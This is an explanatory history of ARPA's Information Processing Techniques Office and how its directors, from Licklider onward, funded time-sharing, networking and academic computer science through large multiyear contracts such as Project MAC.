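# ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office and the creation of academic computer science

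## What was university computing like when ARPA began to fund it?

The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was the computing office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department set up in 1958 to fund long-range research. Between 1962 and 1986, IPTO gave large, often multiyear contracts to a few research groups, most prominently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, no other government agency had as much effect on the field in the 1960s. *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997) credits the office and its contractors with much of the early work on computer networks, graphics and artificial intelligence.

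That record interests anyone who hopes to build a research field by funding it, including those who now fund technical AI safety research (work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not). It is hard to tell how much credit the office deserves, because much of the evidence is recollection, recorded decades later by people who gave or received the money.

### Cards, queues and computing centers

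Around 1960, most people who used a computer never touched it. They punched a program onto cards and left them at a computing center, where an operator ran one job after another, a system called batch processing. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, they came back for a printout later that day or some days later. A programmer who had left out a comma might not find out until the next morning, and would then have to punch a new card and rejoin the queue.

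Keeping a queue of jobs made economic sense because it reduced the processor's idle time, and processor time was more expensive than programmers' time. But the wait for results discouraged people from using computers for work that needed trial and error.

A few people had seen the alternative, interactive computing, in which a user types at a console and gets answers at once. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked on hearing, moved in 1957 to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly to learn digital computing. Licklider (1988), in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, recalled that the firm first bought the cheapest machine it could find. A model that his old analog computer had solved thirty times a second took the new one two and a half days. BBN then acquired the first PDP-1, a much better small computer from the new Digital Equipment Corporation,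 and the staff worked interactively at its console day and night.

Universities bought computers mostly for use in other subjects. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, had divisions for chemistry, physics and biology but none for computing. From 1956 it helped pay for campus computing centers so that physicists and chemists could run their calculations, and by 1970 it had committed $66 million to the centers. Research on computing itself got little money. NSF's first grants for computer science theory, in 1955, came out of the mathematics budget and took up less than a tenth of it. The National Research Council dates the first NSF office for computing to 1962, the year IPTO began, and that office was a program within the Mathematical Sciences Division.

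Few students could take a degree in computer science. Stanford and Carnegie (then the Carnegie Institute of Technology) founded their departments in 1965, and MIT followed in 1968. People learned on the job instead, and one of the largest trainers of programmers was a defense contractor, the nonprofit System Development Corporation (SDC) in Santa Monica. By 1963 SDC had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems, and 6,000 of them had already left for other employers. SDC did not try to keep them because it considered training programmers for the country part of its job.

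There was already a subject to teach. IBM had distributed the programming language FORTRAN in 1957, and in 1958 John McCarthy's group at MIT began to build LISP, which became the main language of artificial intelligence. The National Research Council judged that programming had become a legitimate subject of intellectual inquiry by the early 1960s. When ARPA began to fund the field, it had problems to work on, tools and some very able people, but no departments or patron.

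### How time-sharing works

Time-sharing let many people use one expensive computer at once. The computer ran one user's program for a small fraction of a second, switched to the next user's, and returned to each program so quickly that every user seemed to have the machine to themselves.

Time-sharing works because people are slow compared with computers. Suppose each user types a command every 20 seconds, and each command takes 0.2 seconds of processor time. One user keeps the processor busy 1 percent of the time. Thirty users keep it busy for 6 seconds in every 20, or 30 percent, and most of them get an answer almost immediately because few commands arrive together. In the worst case, all thirty enter a command at the same moment. If the machine gives each command a slice of 0.05 seconds in turn, a full round takes 1.5 seconds, each command needs four rounds, and the last user waits 6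 seconds for an answer.

The slices matter most when somebody has a long job. Say a physicist starts a ten-minute calculation just before a student types one of those 0.2-second commands. In a batch queue the student waits ten minutes. If the machine alternates between them in slices of 0.05 seconds, the student waits 0.4 seconds and the physicist finishes 0.2 seconds late. (These figures leave out the time that the machine loses in switching from one program to another, which a working system has to keep small.)

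Pricing also encouraged laboratories to share computers. The power of a mainframe, the large central computer of the period, rose roughly with the square of its cost, so twice the money bought about four times the power. Two laboratories with $1 million each could pool their money to buy one mainframe, and each would get about twice the computing power it could have bought alone.

Wesley Clark, who designed the advanced TX-2 computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, opposed time-sharing in an MIT study group in 1960. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, explains that the shared systems of the day could not support intensive use of display screens, which Clark considered central to working directly with a computer. Time-sharing made sense at 1960 prices, but small computers were getting cheaper. Ruina (2007), who was ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, recalled in *Dr. Jack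 Ruina* that people had expected computing to resemble electric power, with one big generator and many metered customers, until small machines became good enough to make the generator unnecessary.

Working time-sharing systems existed before ARPA paid for any. BBN built one on its PDP-1 that served two users at first and later five, though Licklider called it mostly an exercise because the computer was so weak that there was little to share. He gave McCarthy most of the credit for pushing the idea of time-sharing. McCarthy had asked MIT for a memory of about a million bits (roughly 125 kilobytes), and the people in charge thought the request was preposterous. MIT's Computation Center had its Compatible Time-Sharing System running in 1961. Federal money from outside ARPA paid for its design. The National Research Council attributes that money to NSF, while Licklider thought it came from the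 Navy.

### Who paid before 1962

The National Research Council estimates that federal money made up about three-quarters of the computer field's funding before 1960. Around 1950, the government spent some $15 million to $20 million a year on computing, a modest amount compared with its spending on missiles and aircraft.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which the Navy created in 1946 to keep scientists working on its problems after the war, supported computing in more ways than any other early patron. It funded conferences, publications and numerical analysis, the mathematics of getting reliable answers from approximate arithmetic. Some of its staff helped found the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's professional society, in 1947. ONR also paid for machines, but its support for the most expensive one was precarious.

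Whirlwind began at MIT in 1944 as the computer for a flight simulator. Jay Forrester, who led the work, turned it into a general-purpose machine that could respond to events as they happened, and its estimated cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947. In 1949 the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was spending nearly 65 percent of its mathematics research budget on Whirlwind. ONR planned to cut the project's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000 in 1951. The Air Force provided money because it needed such a computer for SAGE, a network of radars and control centers that was to warn of Soviet bombers. In all, ONR spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. MIT later earned $25 million in royalties on the magnetic memory that Forrester's team developed for it, more than the two agencies had spent combined.

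SAGE cost between $8 billion and $12 billion, and much of what followed grew out of it. The Air Force had MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to design the system. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, wrote much of the software and spun off SDC to continue the work. Licklider first encountered digital computers on the same project, where he worked as a psychologist among physicists.

These agencies differed in how they paid as well as in how much. NSF mostly made project grants, each for a single project described in the proposal and awarded to a named researcher, the principal investigator, who led the work and answered to the funder for it. NSF chose among proposals by peer review, asking other researchers in the same field to judge them. ONR relied more on its program managers, the officials who chose and oversaw a set of awards, and ARPA later did the same.

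Block funding is a single large award, usually for several years, to a group or laboratory that divides the money among its own projects. A university might instead receive $1 million a year as ten project grants of $100,000, each tied to one investigator's proposal. If one line of work fails in the second year, nobody on campus can move its $100,000 to a better one. With a block grant, the head of the laboratory can move the money the same week. However, outsiders have no say in that choice, and a poor laboratory head can waste the whole million.

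The length of funding also mattered. Ruina admired ONR and the other military offices that supported basic research, but recalled that they funded universities one year at a time, which is awkward for a professor with graduate students to support. ARPA had already taken a different approach in materials science. Shortly before Ruina arrived, it had decided to create university laboratories for the subject, with money guaranteed four or five years ahead and a new building where a university needed one. He thought this was a model of how to run such a program.

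### From Sputnik to a surplus computer

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Four months later the Defense Department established ARPA, outside the Army, Navy and Air Force, to prevent further surprises of that kind. According to DARPA's *50 Years of Bridging the Gap*, the agency's first concerns were space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. (ARPA became DARPA, with a D for Defense, in 1972.) Most of the space work soon went to the new civilian agency NASA and to the armed services, and ARPA's budget fell from about half a billion dollars in fiscal 1959 to just over $200 million in fiscal 1961. ARPA then had a small headquarters, with 50 or 60 professionals by Ruina's recollection, no laboratories of its own, and some room for new subjects.

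ARPA took on computing in June 1961, when the Pentagon's research chief made it responsible for research on command and control, which covers how commanders gather information, reach decisions and send orders. President Kennedy had called for better command and control systems that year. Another reason was that a research program at SDC, the Air Force's main software contractor, would give the company work when it was running short and make use of a large computer, the AN/FSQ-32 or Q-32. The Air Force had ordered the Q-32 as a backup for SAGE and no longer needed it. The first budget was $5.8 million, which included shipping the Q-32 to Santa Monica, installing it and testing it.

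Nothing in this plan pointed to universities or to a new science. ARPA did commission a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, but the report of November 1961 was cautious. The study group thought that people commonly overrated what computers could do for a commander, and that the commander's staff would still have to do most of the information processing. It recommended research on programming, languages for communication between computers and their users, hardware reliability, and processes such as pattern perception, problem solving and learning. Kita points out that the report never mentioned time-sharing, which became the office's first big cause.

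The direction changed when Ruina, an electrical engineer from the University of Illinois, hired Licklider to run the command and control work together with a small new program in behavioral science. Licklider arrived from BBN in October 1962. In a recollection quoted in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (Russell, 2001), he said that his friends at MIT and BBN had "a kind of little religion" about interactive computing, while Ruina was thinking of command and control. Ruina admitted in 2007 that he had been "very hesitant" about the hire, because Licklider seemed to him imaginative but "off in space a little bit". By then the internet had made the appointment look inspired, so the fact that Ruina didn't claim any foresight is a reason to believe him. His account also suggests that the founding of IPTO as a patron of computer science owed a good deal to luck.

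### The directors

Licklider took over ARPA's command and control program in 1962. By 1964, ARPA had separated the computing work from the behavioral science and renamed it Information Processing Techniques. This is why SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in an online directory of archival records, dates the office from 1964, while most accounts date it from 1962. The dates below follow that entry, except for the start of Licklider's first term.

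| Director | Term |
|---|---|
| J.C.R. Licklider | October 1962 – July 1964 |
| Ivan Sutherland | July 1964 – June 1966 |
| Robert Taylor | June 1966 – March 1969 |
| Lawrence Roberts | March 1969 – September 1973 |
| Alan Blue (acting) | 1974 |
| J.C.R. Licklider (second term) | January 1974 – August 1975 |
| David Russell | September 1975 – August 1979 |
| Robert Kahn | August 1979 – September 1985 |
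| Saul Amarel | September 1985 – June 1986 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The abstract of Sutherland's *An Interview with Ivan Sutherland* (1989) gives his term as 1963 to 1965, but Kita and the National Research Council both say he succeeded Licklider in 1964, so he more likely started then. The abstract of Roberts' *Lawrence G. Roberts Interview* (1989) says his term began in 1968. Blue presumably served between Roberts' departure and Licklider's return, a period of months that would fall mostly in 1973. Amarel (1989), like the list, says he became director in 1985.

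In the 1960s the outgoing director could pick his successor, and directors chose people from their own circle. Sutherland and Roberts both came from MIT and Lincoln Laboratory. Taylor came from NASA and had already adopted Licklider's view of computing.

In June 1986 DARPA merged IPTO with another office to form the Information Science and Technology Office. An office called IPTO existed again in the 2000s. DARPA's timeline, *Information Processing Techniques Office*, treats the earlier and later offices as one and ends the history in 2010.

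## What did Licklider want, and whom did he choose to fund?

Licklider came to ARPA with a research program he had already published. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, Robert Fano's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, identified this as the program that Licklider launched at IPTO two years later. Fano was well placed to know but hardly neutral, because he was Licklider's friend and the first director of Project MAC, the large computing project that IPTO funded at MIT.

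### A partner for thinking

Licklider drew part of his case for the partnership from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how he spent his working hours, and he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and saw the answer as soon as each graph was finished. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, then a few seconds reading off what he wanted. He also noticed, with embarrassment, that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved.

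The study had a sample of one, as Licklider admitted. In *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (Pelkey, 2016), recorded in 1988, he told Pelkey he thought he had made the study after BBN got its PDP-1, which would be 1959 at the earliest, but the date in the paper is surely correct.

One of Licklider's two aims for the partnership was to let people use computers while they were still working out what their problem was. A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every case, and if an unforeseen one came up, the process stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider thought many problems would be easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing mistakes.

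His other aim was to make computers useful for decisions that could not wait. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the computing service of the day. The commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle would be long over by the time the commander received the results, a sheet of paper 20 feet long that only suggested a tactic to simulate next.

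Licklider listed what researchers would have to develop first: time-sharing, bigger and better organized memories, easier programming languages, and displays on which a person and a computer could both draw. Time-sharing led him to expect that within 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" could combine the functions of a library with those of a shared computer, and that communication lines could join many such centers into a network. The users would share the cost of the huge memories and complicated programs.

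Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most respects one day, but argued that until then people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". This view let him fund both researchers who wanted to automate thinking and those who wanted to assist it.

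Before he took the job, Licklider made his argument about battles to Ruina and to Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official. According to Fano, he accepted on the understanding that he could run his own program, mainly in universities and not tied to any specific military use. Licklider described a less definite agreement. He told Pelkey that both men had promised to support him, but also that he moved to Washington before he had convinced anybody. Once there, he called his mission interactive computing at every opportunity, until officials who had called it command and control began to use his term.

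### The Intergalactic Computer Network

By April 1963 Licklider had enough contractors to call a meeting. In *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network*, Licklider (1963) apologized for postponing it, admitted that he could not think of a name for their shared enterprise, and set out what he wanted to discuss. Each group was about to write its own languages, compilers and debugging programs. He wanted the groups to see one another's plans before they were settled, and to agree on conventions where the choice was nearly arbitrary. For instance, he saw little point in every center having its own symbol for "type the contents of".

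Most of the memo's detail is in one long example. Licklider imagines himself at a console at SDC with data from a hearing experiment. He has programs that fit curves to data but no good one for plotting them on a grid, so he searches the local files and then those of the other centers, and finds one on a disc in Berkeley. It is in FORTRAN and his own programs are in JOVIAL, so he needs the system to link the two. He tries out curves on the screen with a light pen (a pointing device that the computer can sense), gets a result he likes, and files the new program under the network's naming rules so that others can find it. The example shows how someone would use the thinking center he described in 1960, with a library of programs and data.

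Licklider left the military purpose to the end, when he had a plane to catch. He wrote that everyone understood why ARPA was interested, and he hoped the researchers, by solving their own problems, would produce the technology the military needed. ARPA could deal separately with any problem that came up only in a military setting.

The memo was not a plan for the ARPANET. Licklider told Pelkey that the name was deliberately grandiose and that he and his contractors talked about a network half-jokingly, because getting the time-sharing systems to work took all their effort.

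### Why time-sharing came first

The 1961 study behind the office did not mention time-sharing. Yet by Kita's count, eight of the first nine organizations IPTO funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing. The nine were MIT, Carnegie, Stanford, the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and Los Angeles, SDC, the nonprofit Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and two companies, Information International and Thompson Ramo Wooldridge. Four of the nine also received money for artificial intelligence.

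Kita thought time-sharing was an odd priority for a command and control office, because the early shared systems handled display screens badly. People usually defended time-sharing as a way to save money, but Licklider had written in 1962 that cost was less of a constraint in critical military systems such as SAGE. Kita concluded that Licklider gave time-sharing priority because he wanted his network of thinking centers. As evidence, Kita cited a 1957 manuscript in which Licklider had already sketched linked centers, modeled on SAGE, with several people using each computer at once.

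Licklider's recollections partly support this. He told Pelkey that sharing memory and its contents had mattered more to him than sharing a processor, but he also gave the usual reason, cost. Both reasons were probably true. He needed shared machines for the research he could do immediately, and he liked what they could lead to. The count of eight may also overstate the size of the effort. He had hoped for six or eight time-sharing systems, but when interviewers asked in 1988 what the early contracts had produced, he named systems at Berkeley, SDC and MIT and thought that might be all.

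### How he picked people

Licklider remembered having about $14 million, of which the SDC contract he inherited took $7 million or $9 million. He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest. He thought a useful group needed at least $300,000, because it had to have a computer and people to run it. He also wanted at least one laboratory to get well over $1 million. Ten laboratories at the minimum would have cost $3 million, so the plan fit within the roughly $5 million or $7 million that remained.

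Licklider wanted ten because of what he had seen in Cambridge. Several groups working near one another on related things made each other credible, whereas nobody knew whether to believe a single group that did something new. He hoped to reproduce this around Los Angeles and San Francisco. He also thought of starting a center in Texas or the Midwest, where there was none, but never got round to it.

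Licklider had formed his way of judging people before he became interested in computers. In the early 1950s he recruited psychologists for Lincoln Laboratory from ten or twelve leading graduate schools. He gave candidates a standard verbal analogies test if they had not already taken it, and his rule was to hire anyone who scored 85 or better. He said he was biased toward very bright people and "did not care very much what they knew". He let the recruits spend up to half their time on their doctoral projects, but said that they all dropped them because the laboratory's work was more exciting.

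Licklider told his interviewers that he looked for intelligence in the people he funded at ARPA, though he could not give professors a test for it. He also required that they could be interested in interactive computing. Sutherland, who succeeded him, remembered the principle as getting the best people in the country to work on what they thought was the best program.

Licklider found researchers to fund by traveling. A colleague had warned him that a government official could not write researchers' proposals for them and had to respond to their suggestions. So he went round the laboratories asking whether anyone would like one of the Air Force's surplus SAGE computers, and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the question started conversations that led to proposals. Fano recalled that Licklider visited MIT in mid-October 1962, within weeks of starting the job, and had a tentative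 agreement there by early November.

Otherwise Licklider relied on universities' reputations, conference talks he had heard, and introductions from people he trusted. An interviewer pointed out that Wayne State, Michigan and Georgia Tech had substantial computing centers but did not seem to have received money. Licklider was surprised about Michigan, where he thought he had spent behavioral science funds, but he said that most computing centers ran batch systems and held little promise for his kind of research. He may well have been right, but his reliance on reputations and contacts also meant that a good researcher whom none of his acquaintances knew had a poor chance. His deputy, Buck Cleven, a colonel and former prisoner of war, met the people who came to the Pentagon uninvited to sell something. Licklider estimated that one in 30 or 40 of them had anything worth funding.

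Licklider also turned down work that he could not judge. One visitor had a mathematical technique for engineering that seemed really good to him, but he could not tell whether mathematicians already knew it. He declined, and helped the man find someone who funded mathematics. He also declined a new approach to general relativity after asking physicists about it. He refused a Pentagon official for a different reason. The official had 24 databases and a terminal connected to nothing, and wanted Licklider to link them, but most of the databases ran on batch systems and converting the records would have cost millions.

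He would not fund BBN, his former employer, and when Leo Beranek, one of its founders, came to complain, Licklider sent him to the ARPA director's office. This was a narrow precaution. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who led the artificial intelligence work that IPTO funded at Stanford and MIT, had both been consultants to BBN at Licklider's invitation. Edward Fredkin had worked for him there, and Fredkin's new company got a contract. Licklider kept his money away from the firm, but the people he knew through it were some of the first to benefit. (BBN did well in the end, when ARPA chose it to build much of the ARPANET.)

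### Where the choice of people gave way to the plan

Fredkin's contract was to bring the Cambridge view of computing to SDC. Licklider had not chosen SDC, and he disliked seeing a computer as good as the Q-32 used for batch processing. He cut the company's funds a little and backed Jules Schwartz, an SDC programmer he rated highly, to turn the machine into a time-sharing system. He admitted that this was "cheating a little bit", because SDC's staff had every right to their own vision.

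Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at SRI in Menlo Park, California, had such a vision, and it was close to Licklider's. In 1951 he had decided to devote his career to helping people think with the aid of computer displays. His account, printed with Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, describes years of rejected proposals. One agency wrote to him in 1961 that Palo Alto was too far from the centers of computing expertise for him to find staff. When Licklider reached ARPA in late 1962, Engelbart was, in his words, "figuratively standing at the door" with a proposal that Licklider could not refuse without being inconsistent.

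The money came by early 1963. Engelbart had proposed to buy a local computer and build an interactive workstation around it. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to the Q-32 in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away, and to experiment on a time-sharing system that SDC had not yet finished. Later that year the group got a data link and a small computer in Menlo Park, a CDC 160A, to manage it. Engelbart judged the first year "very unproductive" for the project's purposes, though some of the group's methods for inserting and deleting text were used in an Air Force experiment on the same machine.

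Kita blamed Licklider's direction for the delay, while Engelbart attributed it to various reasons common in pioneering work. Licklider and Engelbart also remembered the money differently. Licklider said that Engelbart had been working with very little money and that ARPA then funded him "pretty well". Engelbart recalled that Licklider was willing to return to something like the original plan but could not offer enough to pay for both a small staff and a computer. The 160A cost well over $100,000 and had about 12 kilobytes of memory. Licklider had set his $300,000 minimum because a group needed both staff and a machine, so by his own standard he underfunded Engelbart's group. Robert Taylor, then at NASA, offered support that Engelbart had not expected, and IPTO's next three directors all supported the work. Licklider chose well in backing Engelbart, but without Taylor's money, his mistake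 about the machine might have ended the project.

Engelbart's group was one of several that Licklider did not start. The Air Force had been paying for some of Engelbart's time since 1959. MIT had its time-sharing project under way, Berkeley had a laboratory and a computer, and SDC had a hundred or more programmers. Licklider explained that he had planned to spend one year in Washington and stayed for two, which was too short to produce anything significant from scratch. He said he therefore had to buy into existing work and finish it, so that visitors would have things to look at "without realizing that I didn't do them". He said he could not point to any technical result of those years as his own.

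Licklider's account is good evidence, because people seldom understate their achievements to historians. It suggests that in its first two years IPTO mostly sped up work that other funders had started. He did claim to have found good people, drawn them into one area and got it moving, which is consistent with the rest of his account.

### A successor who shared the aim

Licklider thought that "maybe the best thing I did was to pick a successor", Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old Army lieutenant. For his doctorate at MIT, Sutherland had written Sketchpad, a program that let a person draw on a computer screen with a light pen. Licklider considered him a true believer in interactive computing and better at it than himself. Licklider and others had already helped get him moved from an Army post in Michigan, where they thought he was wasted, to the National Security Agency. Licklider then discussed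 with ARPA's leaders whether someone so young could manage in the Pentagon.

Sutherland first refused because he thought the job was too big for him, but he accepted after about six weeks of persuasion. He was a lieutenant, and ARPA moved the colonel out of the office because a colonel could not report to a lieutenant. ARPA's director drafted a press release about "Dr. Sutherland", the Pentagon press office changed it to "Lt.", the director changed it back, and the release never appeared. When asked why ARPA had chosen him, Sutherland said he believed that nobody else would take the job. Licklider agreed that it had been hard to find anyone, since most of his colleagues would rather use government money in their own laboratories than spend years in Washington.

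Sutherland inherited four main contracts, at MIT, SDC, Berkeley and Carnegie, and saw no reason to change the office's direction. He telephoned the leading researchers on those contracts for advice about his other decisions. Licklider had picked these researchers, so his choices in 1963 also influenced what Sutherland funded.

According to Telepolis, Sutherland in turn chose Taylor, who brought in Lawrence Roberts. Fano wrote that none of the successors materially departed from Licklider's policies. This fairly describes how they ran the office, but their interests differed. Sutherland put more money into graphics, and unlike Licklider he expected fully automatic systems to replace the partnership of person and computer in the distant future. Taylor was the one who took the network seriously. Kita argued that Taylor did so for his own reason, which was to connect the user communities that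 had formed around the separate time-sharing systems. Roberts at first turned down the job of building the network because he too was more interested in graphics. He later traced his interest in networks to a conversation with Licklider at a conference in November 1964, but when Pelkey asked Licklider about it, Licklider could not remember enough to confirm the story.

For a decade, IPTO had directors who had used computers interactively and wanted everyone else to be able to. This depended on each director finding another such person willing to come to Washington. In 1974 ARPA could find nobody else suitable, so Licklider returned to the job.

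## How did an ARPA contract work?

A director could quickly get money to a group he wanted to fund. Licklider believed that he had taken one contract from concept to signature in two weeks. According to the Good Science Project, a science policy nonprofit, a later rule required an agency to publish a notice of any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days before it could begin to negotiate.

ARPA did not need new laws to move this quickly. The National Research Council credits it with making creative use of four mechanisms that already existed:

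- No-year money is an appropriation that does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so an official has no reason to spend it in a hurry.
- An unsolicited proposal is one that a researcher submits although the agency has not advertised for it.
- In sole-source procurement, the agency negotiates with a single supplier and does not invite competing bids.
- Multiyear forward funding commits money now for work in later years.

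Together they let an official agree on a piece of work with one laboratory and pay for several years of it without holding a competition.

### From a conversation to a proposal

Most awards began with a meeting. Lawrence Roberts told Norberg (1989), in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*, that people with ideas to sell came through his office all day. Researchers went home from these meetings knowing what kind of proposal was likely to succeed. If a complete proposal arrived first, Roberts read it and asked its author to come in. With a newcomer, someone from the office also visited the site to see how good the researchers were, and the first award might be only $50,000.

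Roberts called the process "very introverted" because it mostly meant going back to groups that the office already supported, and newcomers were rare. At MIT, he heard what each part of the project wanted to do and approved only some of it. MIT wrote its overall proposal for the year only after that. He sometimes asked for a rewrite because the proposal was badly written or would be hard to defend in Washington.

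The term "unsolicited" could understate the office's role in starting projects. In *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (McJones, 2008), Taylor, who ran the office before Roberts, said that every IPTO project before the ARPANET came from an unsolicited proposal. But he also described a visit from David Evans, who was leaving Berkeley to head a computer science department at the University of Utah and wanted to discuss funding. Taylor suggested that Evans build a center of excellence in graphics, meaning a group that would receive concentrated, lasting support from ARPA. He had borrowed the idea from ARPA's materials science program. Evans liked the suggestion, and Taylor counted the center among the projects he had started himself.

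Licklider knew that an official was not supposed to write other people's proposals, but he recalled that in some cases "I practically wrote the proposal myself". He did this when a good researcher could not see why the Pentagon wanted milestones (stated interim targets). Licklider had written many proposals himself, and by then he also knew which ones would cause him trouble.

At NSF, the investigator normally chose the problem and wrote the proposal, and the reviewers had taken no part in planning it. A brilliant researcher who wrote poor proposals could do well at ARPA and badly at NSF, and presumably a mediocre researcher who talked well could too.

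### Two approvals

A program manager's proposal needed approval from two people, the director of IPTO and the director of ARPA. Taylor, quoted by the National Research Council, called this short chain of command "the joy of ARPA".

Roberts said he did not need a formal evaluation. He first took something on paper to a meeting with Stephen Lukasik, the ARPA director he worked with most, and explained a group of new plans. Later he sent up the formal order, and Lukasik checked that it matched what he had heard. When the idea was the IPTO director's own, only the ARPA director had to agree. In February 1966 Taylor told Charles Herzfeld, then ARPA's director, that he wanted to connect the time-sharing systems into a network. Herzfeld took $1 million from another program and gave it to him.

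Taylor contrasted this with NSF, where a proposal had to pass a committee. Peer review took longer and let several people object to a strange idea, but it also let them notice a bad one and compare it with other proposals. At IPTO the director made that comparison largely on his own.

IPTO's directors did ask for outside opinions. Roberts asked the principal investigators he already funded what they thought of new ideas, partly to find out whether somebody had tried them before. He thought many of them did not realize they were helping him review proposals. Unlike NSF's reviewers, they often discussed an idea without seeing a proposal, and their advice did not bind him. They also had an interest in his decision, since a new project might use money they could have had.

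### Other agencies' paperwork

After both directors had approved a project, ARPA issued an "ARPA order", which another government office, acting as ARPA's agent, turned into a contract. The agent could be the Navy's ONR, its Air Force or Army counterpart, or a Pentagon purchasing office that Licklider used when he was in a hurry. The agent also checked the contractor's accounts and supplied a monitor, who made sure that progress reports arrived.

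This arrangement let Licklider run the office with a secretary and one colonel. He admitted that ARPA did not consider him a very good manager, but he could always answer that ONR and the Air Force were handling the reports.

The agents had reason to cooperate because they were ambitious and short of money, and ARPA's contracts gave them a part in larger projects than they could afford. Licklider also knew their staff well. If he shook hands on something with Marvin Denicoff of ONR, he considered it settled.

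ONR also helped ARPA find researchers. According to the National Research Council, ONR often gave a researcher a small contract, and ARPA then funded the promising work on a larger scale. ARPA made some decisions quickly because another agency had already tried out the researcher. NSF, by contrast, ran its own reviews and made its own grants.

### Paying several years ahead

Licklider wanted to fund his contractors for three years at a time and add another year as each one passed. He did not expect to stay long, and he wanted the money committed so that nobody could take it away after he left. But this divided his budget by three at the start.

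Suppose a laboratory costs $1 million a year and a director has $6 million. He can start six laboratories if he pays one year at a time, but only two if he pays three years in advance. He makes the large payment only once, because after that $1 million a year keeps each laboratory funded three years ahead.

The National Research Council considers this stability critical for graduate students, who could count on support until they finished their doctorates. An investigator with an NSF project grant had to go through review again to continue.

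When Roberts arrived at the end of 1966, Project MAC had money for three years ahead, which Congress disliked. Roberts could stop paying MAC for a year or two while it drew on its reserve, and spend the money on new projects. He then told Congress that his office was spending at a higher rate and asked for a budget to match.

Roberts remembered going from $16 million to $30 million and then $45 million in this way. Norberg showed him much lower congressional figures, $18 million for 1967 and about $28 million for 1971, but Roberts thought they left out some category of money. His account of the method is believable, but the amounts are doubtful. His account also suggests that forward funding protected a laboratory from sudden cuts only as long as the next director didn't spend the reserve on something else.

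### Reports, visits and renewal

Researchers sometimes submitted their progress reports late. Licklider's deputy, Colonel Cleven, would visit a late contractor, agree that everybody hated bureaucracy, and explain that it would help to get the report done.

Roberts learned more from visits, and he wanted large contracts partly because they made visiting practical. He told his staff to keep the average at about $1 million. Each staff member handled $10 million or more, or about ten contracts at that average. It was feasible to visit one million-dollar laboratory, but not to review ten $100,000 projects separately. On a visit, he looked at what the whole group had produced rather than interviewing every programmer.

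Roberts had another reason for large contracts, which came from watching other military offices. An officer there might have $200,000 a year and award it in pieces of $10,000. That made twenty awards to manage, but the total would pay for only about three full-time people. Roberts argued that the job therefore attracted someone fit to manage three people, and that the decisions were only as good as such a person could make. He argued that a job with $10 million to spend could attract someone much more capable.

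Large contracts also made details harder to see. Roberts conceded that MAC might have been able to "hide some little things". He dealt with this by judging the results as a whole and cutting the total funding if they were poor. He usually sent a researcher who wanted $50,000 to another agency, or had an existing project such as MAC take on the work.

Laboratories renewed their contracts in a yearly negotiation, where block funding gave them less freedom than the term suggests. Roberts told MIT to stop working on compilers, the programs that translate a programming language into a machine's instructions, because he did not think another 10 percent improvement was worth paying for. The researchers were upset, and the university did not want a funder interfering with what its professors studied. Roberts replied that MIT could pay for compilers itself.

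An NSF reviewer who disliked a compiler proposal could only recommend against that grant, whereas Roberts could end a whole line of work at a university in a meeting. But he would also have known what else the laboratory was doing and what it might do instead.

### The Project MAC contract

Licklider's first contract was with MIT for Project MAC, and he expected many people in the government to read the proposal, so he asked for "a statesmanly work". The proposal had to commit MIT to interactive computing and time-sharing, and treat computers as tools for communication as much as calculation. He also wanted an assurance that good people would do the work, and a summer study that would bring in people from across the industry to help define the field.

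Licklider had one condition that was not in the document. He wanted "a lot of help", meaning he could send someone from MIT to visit SDC, or ask researchers to leave their own work for a few days and think about the direction of the whole program. In effect, MIT would supply some of the staff his office lacked.

Robert Fano wrote the proposal after two or three long talks with Licklider. According to *History*, an online account of the Multics operating system, Fano had made major contributions to information theory and written the standard textbook on electromagnetism, but he had learned computing only around 1960, in a course that two younger colleagues taught. Licklider thought him a good writer but worried about the result because so much depended on it.

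The contract did not prescribe which research groups would take part. Licklider said they called it a project and not a laboratory because it would draw on existing groups at MIT, and MIT had a lot of freedom in choosing among their projects. He considered some work essential, including artificial intelligence, time-sharing, graphics, a drawing tablet, and a biologist's computer models of protein molecules, which he thought would make a dramatic demonstration. He was also happy to have some civil engineering programs, but did not much mind if they were left out.

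The Pentagon still counted the project as research on command and control, and *Project MAC*, a page in DARPA's online history, describes it that way.

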